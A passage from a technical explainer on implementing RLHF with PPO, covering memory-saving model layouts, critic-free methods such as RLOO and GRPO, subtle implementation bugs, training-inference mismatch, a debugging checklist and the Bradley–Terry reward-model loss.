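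One remedy is to stop the value loss's gradient at the value head. *ADAPT* (2026) does this for a navigation model by detaching the hidden state before the value head uses it, so the critic can use only the features the policy has learned. Other recent programs let the value loss update the shared layers and control the interference with $c$. *SAPO* (2026), for example, updates one transformer with the policy and value losses in a single backward pass.

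### Frozen lower layers in trlX

When the critic is a value head on the policy, the reference model is still a complete second network. trlX's "hydra" layout removes much of that duplication by freezing the policy's lower layers. Those layers always match the reference model's, so one copy can serve both. The program runs the text through the shared layers once, then separately through the top layers it is training and a frozen copy of them from before training.

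If half of a 7-billion-parameter model is frozen, the trained half takes 56 GB, the frozen half shared with the reference model takes 7 GB, and the reference model's separate top half takes another 7 GB. The total of 70 GB is 44% less than the 126 GB needed for a fully trained policy and a complete reference model. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) measured savings of nearly 50% on larger models. On their sentiment task, every model size tested, from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, still reached its maximum reward with about half its layers frozen.

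Freezing too many layers limits what the policy can learn. When Havrilla and colleagues trained only the top two layers, the reward fell, and it fell further for larger models. They suspect that larger models learn most of their complex features in the middle layers.

Sentiment is an easy reward to maximise, so the experiments on summarising Reddit posts are more informative. In those, the researchers trained only the top eight layers. At 6 and 20 billion parameters, people preferred the PPO model's summaries to the SFT model's more than 70% of the time. Freezing the other layers also kept the policy closer to its starting point, and in some runs the researchers could drop the KL penalty.

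### Adapters that switch off

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the whole network and trains a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, then $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the policy initially behaves exactly like the SFT model.

To recover the reference model, the program skips the adapter $BA$ and runs the network with $W$ alone. This needs no second copy of the weights, but it still takes a second pass over the text. The program must keep the adapter separate from $W$, and $W$ must already include the results of SFT. If SFT used its own adapter and that adapter was never merged into $W$, switching off all adapters would give the original pretrained model, and the KL penalty would pull the policy towards that model instead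 of the SFT model.

Havrilla and colleagues found that LoRA cut memory use to a third on a 6.9-billion-parameter model while training 0.03% of the parameters. Combining LoRA with hydra and the memory-saving library DeepSpeed reduced the memory overhead for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by up to 75%.

Santacroce and colleagues also share weights between the critic and the reward model. Their critic is the reward model plus an adapter, so switching off the adapter gives back the reward model. Because the actor and reference model share weights in the same way, training needs two copies of the base weights instead of four, which saved about 20% of memory with no loss in performance.

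The full method, Hydra-RLHF, needs only one copy of the model. It first trains a single network with two heads, one that predicts the next token and one that scores responses. PPO then adds one adapter for the policy and another for the critic. With both adapters switched off, the network provides the reference probabilities and the reward. Despite its name, Hydra-RLHF doesn't use trlX's arrangement of layers.

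The table gives the memory per GPU for Llama 7B. The first row is the estimate for full PPO, and the others are measurements.

| Method | Sequences per GPU | Models (GB) | Activations (GB) | Total (GB) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 1 | 111.8 | 101.3 | 220 | – |
| LoRA, four base copies | 1 | 53.2 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 18.75 |
| Hydra-RLHF, two adapters | 4 | 15.9 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 6.47 |
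| Hydra-RLHF, one shared adapter | 4 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 67.9 | 5.01 |

Hydra-RLHF used the memory it saved to fit a larger batch, which cut the time per sample by 65%, so its total memory use is no lower than LoRA's.

GPT-4 then judged the models' responses on four datasets. With two adapters, Hydra-RLHF had an average win rate of 55.5% against the other methods, compared with 50.7% for ordinary LoRA and 48.6% for the SFT model. With one adapter for both policy and critic, it averaged 46.5%, and the researchers needed several attempts to find settings that worked. The two versions differ mainly in whether the value loss can change the policy's weights, so this is fairly direct evidence that the interference described above can do real harm, although the single adapter did slightly better on one dataset.

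Merging the models into one network also worked less well for a small model. On OPT 1.3B, ordinary LoRA had a win rate of 56.6%, compared with 52.3% for Hydra-RLHF. The merged network was already worse than the SFT model before PPO began, perhaps because a small model has less capacity for two tasks. Hydra-RLHF is probably a poor choice for the smallest GPT-2, which is about a tenth the size of OPT 1.3B and benefits least from the memory savings.

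Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, merges only the critic and the reward model. An ordinary reward model learns to score finished responses, and its scores for partial ones are mostly noise. Given only the first half of each response in a pair, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 51% of the time. Also training the model to predict the final score at each token raised this to 85%. The frozen model can then serve as the critic too, which reduced peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar scores on a validation reward model. However, a frozen critic can't learn to predict future KL penalties or adjust as the policy changes. Nikulkov also tested a version that trains a LoRA critic on top of the frozen reward model, and its results did not differ significantly from those of ordinary PPO when judged by a language model.

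### No critic

RLOO and GRPO sample several responses to each prompt and use their rewards to calculate the baseline. For response $i$ out of $K$, the advantages are

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four responses to the same prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1:

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
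|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. *Back to Basics* (2024), which applies RLOO to language models, likens the average reward of the other responses to a "parameter-free value-function". As Lambert explains, leaving out a response's own reward keeps the gradient unbiased. Subtracting the average of all four rewards would give advantages of ±0.5, three-quarters the size of RLOO's, which would shrink the average gradient but not change its direction.

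Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. (The table uses the population formula. PyTorch's default formula divides by $K-1$ and gives ±0.87.) Tiny and possibly meaningless differences can therefore count as much as large ones when the rewards come from a reward model or classifier rather than a rule that returns only 0 or 1. For this reason, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* left out the division in its main comparisons on control tasks, which have continuous rewards. TRL's GRPO trainer lets users turn it off with `scale_rewards=False`, though the size of each update then depends on the scale of the rewards.

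Rules that return 0 or 1 can give every response to a prompt the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the program learns nothing from that group. With a 90% success rate, this happens to 66% of groups of four and 19% of groups of 16. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, note that such groups become more common as the policy improves. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO took 528 GPU-hours, while DAPO, a variant that discards these groups and samples replacements, took 905. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict each prompt's success rate and skipped prompts that looked too easy or too hard. This took 530 GPU-hours and recovered most of DAPO's gain in accuracy.

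Groups also use up the sampling budget. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that each response in a group could have answered a different prompt, and that the program has to wait for the whole group to finish. Its method uses neither a critic nor a group.

Training all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter policy without a critic takes 140 GB, including the reference model and reward model. Adding a value head to the policy takes the same amount, so GRPO saves a lot of memory only when compared with using a separate critic.

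### No reference model

If β, the weight on the KL penalty, is zero, the program doesn't need the reference model. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* uses this setting by default because several recent studies found that GRPO could do without the penalty. Those studies concern reasoning tasks, where the reward usually comes from checking an answer. A reward model is easier to exploit than such a check, and when β is zero, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near text that the reward model can judge well.

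Setting β to zero removes the KL penalty and the need for a reference model. This saves only 14 GB of the 126 GB that a fully trained policy and its reference model occupy. With LoRA, it saves no memory and only avoids the extra pass over the text. TRL also stops logging the KL when β is zero, so the user loses that measure of drift. A very small positive β restores it.

The next table compares the memory each layout needs for 7-billion-parameter models, excluding activations. The LoRA rows assume rank-128 adapters, as in Santacroce and colleagues' experiments. Each adapter takes about 5 GB for Llama 7B.

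| Layout | Trained | Frozen | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate networks | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 |
| Value head on the policy | Policy with value head | Reference, reward model | 140 |
| trlX hydra, half frozen | Top half of policy, value head | Shared lower half, reference's top half, reward model | 84 |
| LoRA, four base copies | Two adapters | Four networks | 66 |
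| LoRA, adapters switched off for reference and reward | Two adapters | Two networks | 38 |
| Hydra-RLHF | Two adapters | One network | 24 |
| No critic | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 |
| No critic or reference, rule-based reward | Policy | None | 112 |

### Where the critic starts

A separate critic can start from the reward model, from the SFT model with a new value head, or from random weights. The first two are closely related because a reward model usually starts as the SFT model with a new head, as Hugging Face describes. It is then trained on comparisons to give higher scores to the finished responses people prefer. This training is useful for a critic, but *GRPO-λ* (2025) points out that a reward model doesn't predict the reward the policy can expect. Nikulkov found that a critic initialized from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate.

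*Tulu 3* (2024) reports the clearest comparison in favour of starting the critic from a reward model. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers checked by a rule. The researchers started the critic from either a general reward model or the DPO model that was also the initial policy, and tried six values of β with each. Starting from the reward model gave the best GSM8K score and higher average scores across the other tests. They didn't test starting the critic from the SFT model or from random weights.

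When a rule supplies the reward, initialising the critic from a reward model requires extra training, because the reward model has no other use. For the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, training the reward model took 9 hours on eight GPUs, while reinforcement learning took 65 hours on the same number.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found a smaller difference. Critics initialized from the reward model and critics initialized from the SFT model with a random head converged to similar results, and the choice affected only numerical stability early in training. Neither experiment tested a critic with entirely random weights, which would have to learn to process text from the rewards alone.

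Another option is to train the critic before PPO begins, which can matter a great deal for long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), ordinary PPO on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, while GRPO scored 35.8. PPO reached 41.9 when the critic was trained for 100 steps beforehand and the policy and critic used separate values of λ. Removing either change lowered the score considerably.

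Nikulkov, however, found that in RLHF with a reward model, freezing the policy for 25 steps while the critic trained gave worse results than training both from the start. A minimal program with short responses can therefore reasonably start its critic from the SFT model, or from the reward model if it already has one, and skip training the critic alone first unless early training is unstable.

### What a program loses without a critic

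*Le Critique* (2026) describes the loss of token-by-token credit as the theoretical drawback of critic-free methods. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found a practical drawback in classical reinforcement learning, where PPO with a learned critic did substantially better than every critic-free alternative in all the tested environments except CartPole, a simple balancing task.

In the language-model experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points on mathematics with batches of 4 and 16 responses. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. The critic also saved computation at the smaller sizes. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation.

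The paper explains this pattern by measuring how closely a batch's gradient points in the direction of the true gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine of the angle between them is approximately

$$\frac{c_g}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c_g$ is the cosine for the method's average gradient, and $\nu$ measures the noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above $c_g$. A critic usually lowers both numbers: it reduces noise, but its errors tilt the average gradient away from the true one. In the hardest control task, GRPO's noise was about 4,032. If its average gradient pointed in exactly the right direction, a batch of 64 would give a cosine of only 0.125, and a batch of 4,032 would give 0.71. The critic's lower noise is therefore most valuable when batches are small.

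A critic can also replace the extra responses that a group baseline needs. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) matched or beat a baseline of 16 responses per prompt while sampling only one, with the same total number of responses. They first had to limit the critic's output to the range of possible rewards, because an ordinary value head can predict 3 when the reward is always 0 or 1. They also had to train the critic on the final reward instead of a target that included its own predictions, and stop normalising the advantages. Limiting the output is easy when the reward comes from a classifier or a rule, but many reward models have no fixed range. Both methods in the comparison also used a more stable version of PPO's clipping, so the result doesn't show that an unmodified PPO program would do as well.

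*Li²SAO* (2026) suggests that how much a critic helps also depends on the length and structure of the task. Its critic helped to assign credit over long sequences of tool use, but on single-turn reasoning it was little better than using one baseline for the whole response. Early in training, the critic-based method lagged behind GRPO in both settings because its critic wasn't yet accurate.

These results are difficult to apply directly to RLHF, because most of the language-model tasks had checkable answers and the critics in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* received hidden information such as the reference answer. Human preferences rarely come with a reference answer, which makes the critic's predictions harder in RLHF. A GPT-2 program with 24-token responses also has less credit to divide between tokens, so the critic probably helps mainly by providing a baseline from one response per prompt.

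## Small coding choices that change the result

Two PPO programs can implement the same equations and still train noticeably different models. The differences come from details that papers often leave out, such as which token pads the shorter sequences in a batch or where the optimiser adds a tiny constant. The best evidence comes from two attempts to rebuild OpenAI's early RLHF work and compare the results with the originals. Hugging Face's 2024 TRL documentation, *PPOv2 Trainer*, lists both among the references for its rewritten trainer.

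### Two reproductions

The "usually, he would" example comes from a 2023 Hugging Face write-up by Huang, Liu and von Werra, who rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch. They used both versions to train GPT-2 to continue text with positive sentiment or physical description, and the learning curves were nearly identical. OpenAI's version would run only on eight GPUs with 32 GB of memory each. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupt or missing, so they substituted similar datasets.

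The reproduction matched OpenAI's results only on the two style tasks. Summarisation runs took almost four days and were brittle. The reward went up, but the samples showed overfitting, and the researchers struggled to reproduce the copying behaviour OpenAI had reported.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts. They trained the SFT model, reward model and PPO policy from Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds at each size. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. GPT-3.5 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

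Larger models won more often, as in OpenAI's results, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of its comparisons. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. Length may explain some of that 80%, because PPO summaries were longer than SFT summaries and won more often as they got longer. But PPO still beat SFT at similar summary lengths.

### Padding and positions

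Prompts differ in length, but a batch has to be a rectangular array, so programs fill the gaps with padding tokens. GPT-2 also takes each token's position as an input, and padding can shift it. Suppose a program pads the prompt "usually" to three tokens and the response is ", he would":

| | padding | padding | "usually" | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting real tokens only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
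| Counting every token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the second row, GPT-2 processes "usually" as the third token of a text instead of the first, which changes the log-probabilities even if the model ignores the padding. With Hugging Face's model library, Huang, Liu and von Werra had to supply the positions shown in the first row during training. The library's generation function already computes these positions, and generation collapsed when the three also supplied them to that function.

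A mistake in the token positions can be hard to notice. If the positions are wrong only in the training pass, PPO's ratio still starts at 1, because both of its log-probabilities contain the same error. Training then adjusts probabilities that the policy doesn't use when it generates text.

In the summarisation task, each prompt ends with "TL;DR:", which cues the model to begin the summary. Cutting long prompts off at 512 tokens would remove this cue, so the 2024 program drops the post's last paragraph instead.

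### Where a response ends

GPT-2 has an end-of-text token but no padding token, so many programs use the end-of-text token for padding too. An older TRL page, Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, recommends this in its generation settings. But the SFT loss ignores padding, so if the two tokens are the same, it also ignores the end-of-text token that closes each example, and the model gets no training in when to stop. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing. They used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to stop.

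The opposite mistake is to treat padding as part of the response. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, describes such a bug in verl, another reinforcement learning library. When a response had no end token, verl treated the padding after it as real text and included it in the KL, the advantages and the loss. Verma's fix is to exclude every padding token from the calculation, which is safe only if padding has its own token. If it shares the end token, the fix also excludes genuine end tokens.

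The end token also affects the reward. The 2024 reward models learned only from their output at that token, so their outputs at other positions mean little. In one example, the output was −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark after it and 0.65 at the end token. A response that reaches the length limit without an end token has no defined score, so the program gives it −1. OpenAI's 2019 code had a similar rule for the style tasks. It always sampled 24 tokens, cut the text at the first full stop from token 16 onwards, and gave −1 if there wasn't one.

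Giving unfinished responses a fixed score of −1 penalizes them only if finished responses usually score higher. For one Reddit post in the 2024 paper, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave a finished summary from the 1-billion-parameter SFT model a score of −3.42. If that were typical, a policy could raise its reward by rambling until it hit the length limit. The scores of the SFT model's responses are therefore worth checking before choosing the constant.

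### Dropout and temperature

Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of a network's activations to zero during training, which helps prevent overfitting. GPT-2's standard configuration uses a rate of 10%. With dropout on, two passes over the same text with the same weights give different log-probabilities.

Dropout can change a token's log-probability between two passes through the same model, and PPO treats the difference as a change in the policy. If the log-probability of "would" is −3.23 when it is first recorded and −3.02 on the first training pass, the ratio is 1.23 before any update. For a token with a positive advantage, that is outside the clipping range, so the token contributes nothing to the policy update. Dropout also adds noise to the KL penalty. OpenAI turned dropout off for policy training, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues turned it off in all three stages.

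Temperature causes a different mismatch. A sampler divides the model's score for each possible token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At the 2024 study's temperature of 0.7, the sampler picks the first token 81% of the time. A training pass that leaves out the division gives that token a probability of 73%, so PPO adjusts a different distribution from the one the text was sampled from. In an informal test by Huang, Liu and von Werra, leaving out the division made the KL rise faster than expected and worsened performance.

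Settings that stop the sampler from choosing unlikely tokens create the same kind of gap. OpenAI's code samples from the whole vocabulary. A KL estimate that stays below zero is one symptom of a gap, and the *Training FAQ* advises users who see this to return to its recommended generation settings.

### Whitening

Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch and divides by its standard deviation. OpenAI's code whitens twice. It first whitens the per-token rewards but adds the mean back afterwards, and later whitens the advantages without adding it back. The table applies both versions to an example from the 2023 write-up, with three responses of three tokens each:

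| Original values | Whitened, mean added back | Whitened, mean removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 0.05, 0.44, 0.83 | −1.55, −1.16, −0.77 |
| 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 | 1.21, 1.60, 1.99 | −0.39, 0, 0.39 |
| 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.37, 2.76, 3.15 | 0.77, 1.16, 1.55 |

Every original value is positive, but removing the mean makes four of them negative. In the earlier example, the advantages for the comma, "he" and "would" were 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305, all positive and nearly equal. If those three tokens were the whole batch, whitening would turn their advantages into 1.41, −0.58 and −0.83, and PPO would lower the probability of "he" and "would" even though the response scored well. A larger batch makes this less likely because the mean comes from many responses.

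As with GRPO's advantages, PyTorch's default variance formula changes the result, here making the first whitened reward 0.14 instead of 0.05. The difference is negligible with thousands of tokens.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At similar lengths, the two versions did about equally well, so most of the drop in preference seems to come from length.

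The algebra suggests one possible cause. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the whitened reward is

$$\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu=\frac{r}{\sigma}+\mu\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The last term is the same for every token. If $\mu$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the term is −0.05, so ten extra tokens lower the total reward by 0.5. In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, every response had 24 tokens, so this penalty couldn't favour short responses, but the 2024 study's summaries could vary in length. The study didn't test this explanation.

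### One epsilon, two versions of Adam

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant called epsilon that limits the step when gradients are tiny. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also corrects them early in training. PyTorch and TensorFlow make that correction at different points, but both updates fit one formula:

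$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+c_t},\qquad \alpha_t=\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $t$ counts updates, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how fast the averages change. In TensorFlow, $c_t$ is $\varepsilon$. In PyTorch, it is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the common value $\beta_2=0.999$, PyTorch's constant is 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's on the first update and reaches about 80% of it after 1,000 updates.

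With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ and a gradient of $10^{-5}$, Adam's first step is half the learning rate in PyTorch and 3% of the learning rate in TensorFlow. With a gradient of 0.01, the two steps are almost equal. PyTorch therefore makes larger updates early in training, mainly to parameters with small gradients.

To measure the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each optimiser. These are the results after two epochs:

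| | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With the same nominal epsilon, PyTorch's version clipped 4.4 times as often and produced an approximate KL about six times as large. Rewriting the formula removed nearly all the difference.

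GPT-2 performed about the same with either optimiser, but the much larger GPT-2 XL had bigger spikes in KL and score with PyTorch's version. In one sentiment run, the KL from the reference model reached 17.5, while the controller's target was 6.

PyTorch's formula is valid, and the 2024 study got good results with it, using AdamW, a variant of Adam, and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$. But someone who copies an epsilon and a learning rate from a TensorFlow program into PyTorch gets an optimiser that behaves differently, and may wrongly attribute any resulting instability to PPO.

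### A bug that flipped two signs

OpenAI's 2019 post on fine-tuning GPT-2 describes a bug, introduced while reorganising the code, that flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers explain that this would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

The explanation makes most sense if "the reward" means the whole quantity $r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. Flipping its sign gives $-r+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which rewards the policy for moving away from normal text. Flipping the KL term again gives $-r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which trains the policy to produce the lowest-scoring text it can while staying fluent.

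OpenAI had told its labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it finished. The KL curve would probably not have revealed the problem, since the penalty was still working, but anyone who read the samples would have noticed it immediately. OpenAI suggests something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, so that any labeller could stop a faulty run.

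### When sampling and training disagree

Large systems sample with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and train with separate software. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while the training software gave them 0.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace the problem to BF16, the 16-bit number format most language models now use. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. Because FP16 has finer steps, less rounding error accumulates over a response, and training was more stable in FP16 across several algorithms and model families. But FP16 covers a narrower range of values, so programs have to scale up the loss to stop small gradients from rounding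 to zero.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the mismatch can ruin a run by itself. It introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose log-probabilities match the training software's exactly, and compares it with vLLM on mathematics problems. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward under vLLM fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.753.

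Another test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and the reward fell with both ways of getting the old log-probabilities for PPO's ratio. When the training software recomputed them, as the minimal program's pseudocode does, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps and later to almost zero. When the program used the log-probabilities from vLLM, the reward dropped to about 0.4. With VeXact, the reward stayed at around 0.93. In the recomputed run, the estimated KL between the old and updated policies looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

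A common remedy is truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed. It multiplies each token's gradient by

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\ C\Big)$$

so tokens the sampler chose too often count for less, and the cap $C$ stops a few extreme ratios from dominating. In the VeXact experiments, this correction came close to the exact engine when the program also discarded responses with a large total mismatch.

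According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a fixed cap on the ratio of a token's training probability to its sampling probability mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about. If the training software puts a token's odds at three times the sampler's, the ratio is 2.8 when the training probability is 0.1 but only 1.02 when it is 0.99. The paper proposes a cap that tightens as the probability rises, which gave the best average on five mathematics tests for all three models tried. All three were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The mismatch between training software and sampler is worse in such models because a rounding difference can change which parts a token goes through.

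The mismatch can also stop learning without any collapse. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test of a new GRPO trainer in which the reward was minus the response's length. Any working algorithm should learn to write shorter responses within a few steps, but this one didn't. According to a summary on Thomas Wolf's social media account, roughly 18% of tokens were clipped early in training, although the policy had barely changed. Removing the precision gap from the ratio or turning off clipping fixed the problem. Dropout has much the same effect on PPO.

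These experiments used rewards that a program can compute, and the GRPO runs allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Errors can build up far less in a GPT-2 program with 24-token responses, but switching to vLLM for speed introduces some of this risk.

### Bugs in shared libraries

Popular libraries can have such mistakes too. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs that had weakened the SFT models in several published comparisons. One was in DeepSpeed, a memory-saving library. When a program kept the optimiser's data in CPU memory and split a batch into smaller pieces, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimiser. The bug dated from September 2024 and also affected TRL users with that setup.

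The other bug averaged the loss within each piece of a batch, then averaged those averages, instead of averaging over all response tokens. If one piece has 10 response tokens with an average loss of 3 and another has 90 with an average loss of 1, the average over all tokens is 1.2, but the average of the two averages is 2. Each token in the short piece then counts nine times as much as one in the long piece.

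On a 7-billion-parameter model, the SFT test average was 48.3 with bugs in both the loss and the optimiser. Fixing only the loss raised it to 49.1, fixing only the optimiser raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. Training with a separate library that had neither bug gave 53.8. The faulty runs had finished normally and produced plausible models, so the problem was found only with the help of a second implementation.

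Verma lists other failures that give no error message. In one TRL setup, the updated weights never reached vLLM, so the reward never changed. When a reward function returns nothing, TRL also treats the result as 0, which could be a good score when most others are negative.

### Checks for a small program

Most of these errors show up in tests that take a few minutes on GPT-2:

1. **Padding.** Run the same text with and without padding. The log-probabilities should agree up to rounding. For comparison, moving the padding from one side to the other changed the 2024 study's largest reward model's average score by 0.0005.
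2. **The first batch.** Before any update, every PPO ratio should be 1 and every log-probability difference from the reference model should be 0. Dropout breaks both.
3. **The sampler.** Compare the log-probabilities the sampler used with those from the training pass. This catches a missing temperature, which the previous test misses if the training code leaves it out everywhere. Swift, a training library, logs the average importance weight, which should be 1, and the effective sample size. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give an effective sample size of 0.57, where 1 is ideal. The largest difference is worth logging as well, because an average can hide a few extreme tokens.
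4. **Signs.** Score one clearly good response and one clearly bad one, and follow both numbers through to the advantages. Then make a token likelier than it is under the reference model and confirm that its KL term lowers the reward. The program should stop if a score isn't a finite number.
5. **Endings.** Count the responses without an end token and compare their fixed score with the scores of finished ones.
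6. **Gradients.** Process a batch whole and then in pieces. The gradients that reach the optimiser should be the same.
7. **An easy reward.** Train on something with an obvious answer, such as short responses. The example command in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses a dummy reward model, which shows that the trainer runs but not that it learns.
8. **Samples.** Print a few responses every few updates, and read some before leaving a run overnight.
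9. **Seeds.** Repeat any comparison with at least three random seeds, which Verma considers a minimum. Two of the 2024 study's 1-billion PPO runs overoptimised and won under 20% of their comparisons, though they differed from the other runs at that size only in their seeds.

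## Training a reward model from human comparisons

So far the reward has come from a function that returns one number for each prompt and response. A reward model learns that function from people's choices. A labeller reads a prompt and several responses and picks the best, and the network learns to give that response a higher score than the others. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because people in their early experiments had struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. They showed four responses at a time to get more information from each prompt a labeller read, but most later work uses pairs.

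Choices are noisy too. When Ziegler and colleagues chose among four summaries or sentiment samples, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to pairwise comparisons and gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

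### From a choice to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, describes noisy comparisons. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. As Lambert shows, writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of a score difference:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

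Here $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss for the pair is the negative log of this probability:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.9. The difference is 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77 and a loss of 0.26. If the labeller had picked the other response, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46.

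Ziegler and colleagues' four-way version of the loss has the exponentials of all four responses' scores in the denominator. Their paper omits the loss's minus sign, so minimising the formula as printed would train the network to score the chosen response lowest.

The gradient pushes the two scores apart in proportion to $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen score minus the rejected one. For the example pair, this factor is 0.23. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 when the network strongly favours the rejected response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that the gradient is largest when the two scores are similar, which isn't quite right. An easy pair that a labeller gets wrong therefore produces a larger gradient than a close pair labelled correctly.

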